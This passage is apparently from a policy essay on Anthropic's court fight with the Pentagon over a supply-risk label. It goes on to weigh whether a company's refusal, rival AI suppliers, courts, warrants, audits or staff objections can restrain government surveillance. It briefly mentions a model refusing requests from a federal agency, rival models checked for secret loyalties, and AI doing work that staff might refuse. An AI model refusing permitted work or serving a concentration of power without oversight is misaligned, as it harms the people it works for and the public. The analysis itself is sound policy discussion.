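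The D.C. Circuit reached a different conclusion under the other law. Its majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. At the May hearing, the two judges who later formed that majority suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be reason enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

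The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If unpredictability and distrust are enough to justify excluding Anthropic, the government could therefore exclude almost any AI company it had fallen out with. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

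The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to hear it because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small basis for a forecast. For now, the two rulings leave Anthropic shut out of Pentagon work but able to sell to other agencies.

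### Whether a firm can check a state

So far, the government has punished Anthropic but hasn't made it drop its terms. Anthropic has withheld its own model for certain uses, but it can't stop the government from using someone else's. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised the same concerns.

Competition makes a government less dependent on one company, which protects the public from that company's power, but it also makes it easier for the government to find a willing supplier. If each company independently had an 80 per cent chance of refusing an abusive request, two companies would both refuse 64 per cent of the time, and five would all refuse only about 33 per cent of the time.

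Anthropic's terms were also hard to enforce. The company couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude or technically block a forbidden use, so it might never have found out if an agency had secretly broken the contract. Training can make a model refuse some requests, as happened in 2025 when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version. But Anthropic worked with the government to fix that problem, and the Pentagon used a version designed for national security.

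The government's supporters object in principle to a private company acting as a check. According to MeriTalk, acting attorney general Todd Blanche said in April that military authority belongs to the president and the Department of War, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but that the military faces uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

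This is a reasonable concern, because voters can't remove Anthropic's management, and a company might use the same power to obstruct a policy that most people support. It is a good argument for choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker one for barring defence contractors from all business with the company.

The penalty may also influence companies outside the dispute. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A smaller company facing the same loss might have given in. Anthropic warns in its petition that other American companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. This effect would be difficult to measure, because companies that accept a demand have little reason to announce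 it.

### Five checks on surveillance power

A company's refusal is only one possible safeguard. Five others could stop surveillance from turning into concentrated power, each with a different weakness:

| Check | How it could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several rival holders | Nobody has the only powerful model | All of them may serve the same government |
| Courts | A judge can end an illegal programme | People can't sue over surveillance they don't know about |
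| Warrants | An officer needs permission before a search | Agencies may buy the data or remove the check |
| Independent audit | Outsiders can see how officials use the system | The government may limit access or dismiss the auditors |
| Refusal by staff | Illegal orders fail or become public | AI may take over the work |

Whether rival holders of AI keep power from concentrating depends on who they are. A government that buys AI from three companies can use each system to check the others for secret loyalties, but this doesn't restrain a president who controls all three. To restrain the president, the legislature, the courts and the opposition would need capable models of their own and the legal right to examine what the executive is doing.

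Courts can act quickly when someone brings a case. Anthropic won its first order within a month of the penalty, but it knew about the penalty and could afford good lawyers. Nikolay Glukhin, a Russian activist whom Moscow's metro cameras identified after a solo protest in 2019, did not win at the European Court of Human Rights until 2023. By then Russia no longer recognised the court's authority, and a ruling is useful only if the government obeys it or can be made to.

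Warrants can prevent harm before it occurs. They would be harder to evade if the data stayed encrypted until a court supplied the key, because removing the warrant check from the software would not decrypt the files. Congress would also have to close the loophole that lets agencies avoid the court by buying data.

An auditor could uncover abuses that the victims don't know about, but it has to be independent in practice. In 2025 President Trump fired the three Democrats on the American board that reviews counterterrorism surveillance, leaving it with one member. Auditors would be better protected if the legislature appointed them, with guaranteed places for the opposition, and the executive could not dismiss them.

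Staff can object even when their employer might gain from staying silent. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their companies compete with it. AI weakens the check that staff objections provide more directly than it weakens any other, because software can do work that people might have refused.

A law could require human approval for important decisions, but the protection this gives would depend on how many people do the approving. If each official had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to an abusive programme, a single approver would almost never stop it. With 300 independent approvers, the chance that at least one objected would be about 95 per cent. Requiring a human signature on every arrest therefore adds little protection if the same official signs them all.
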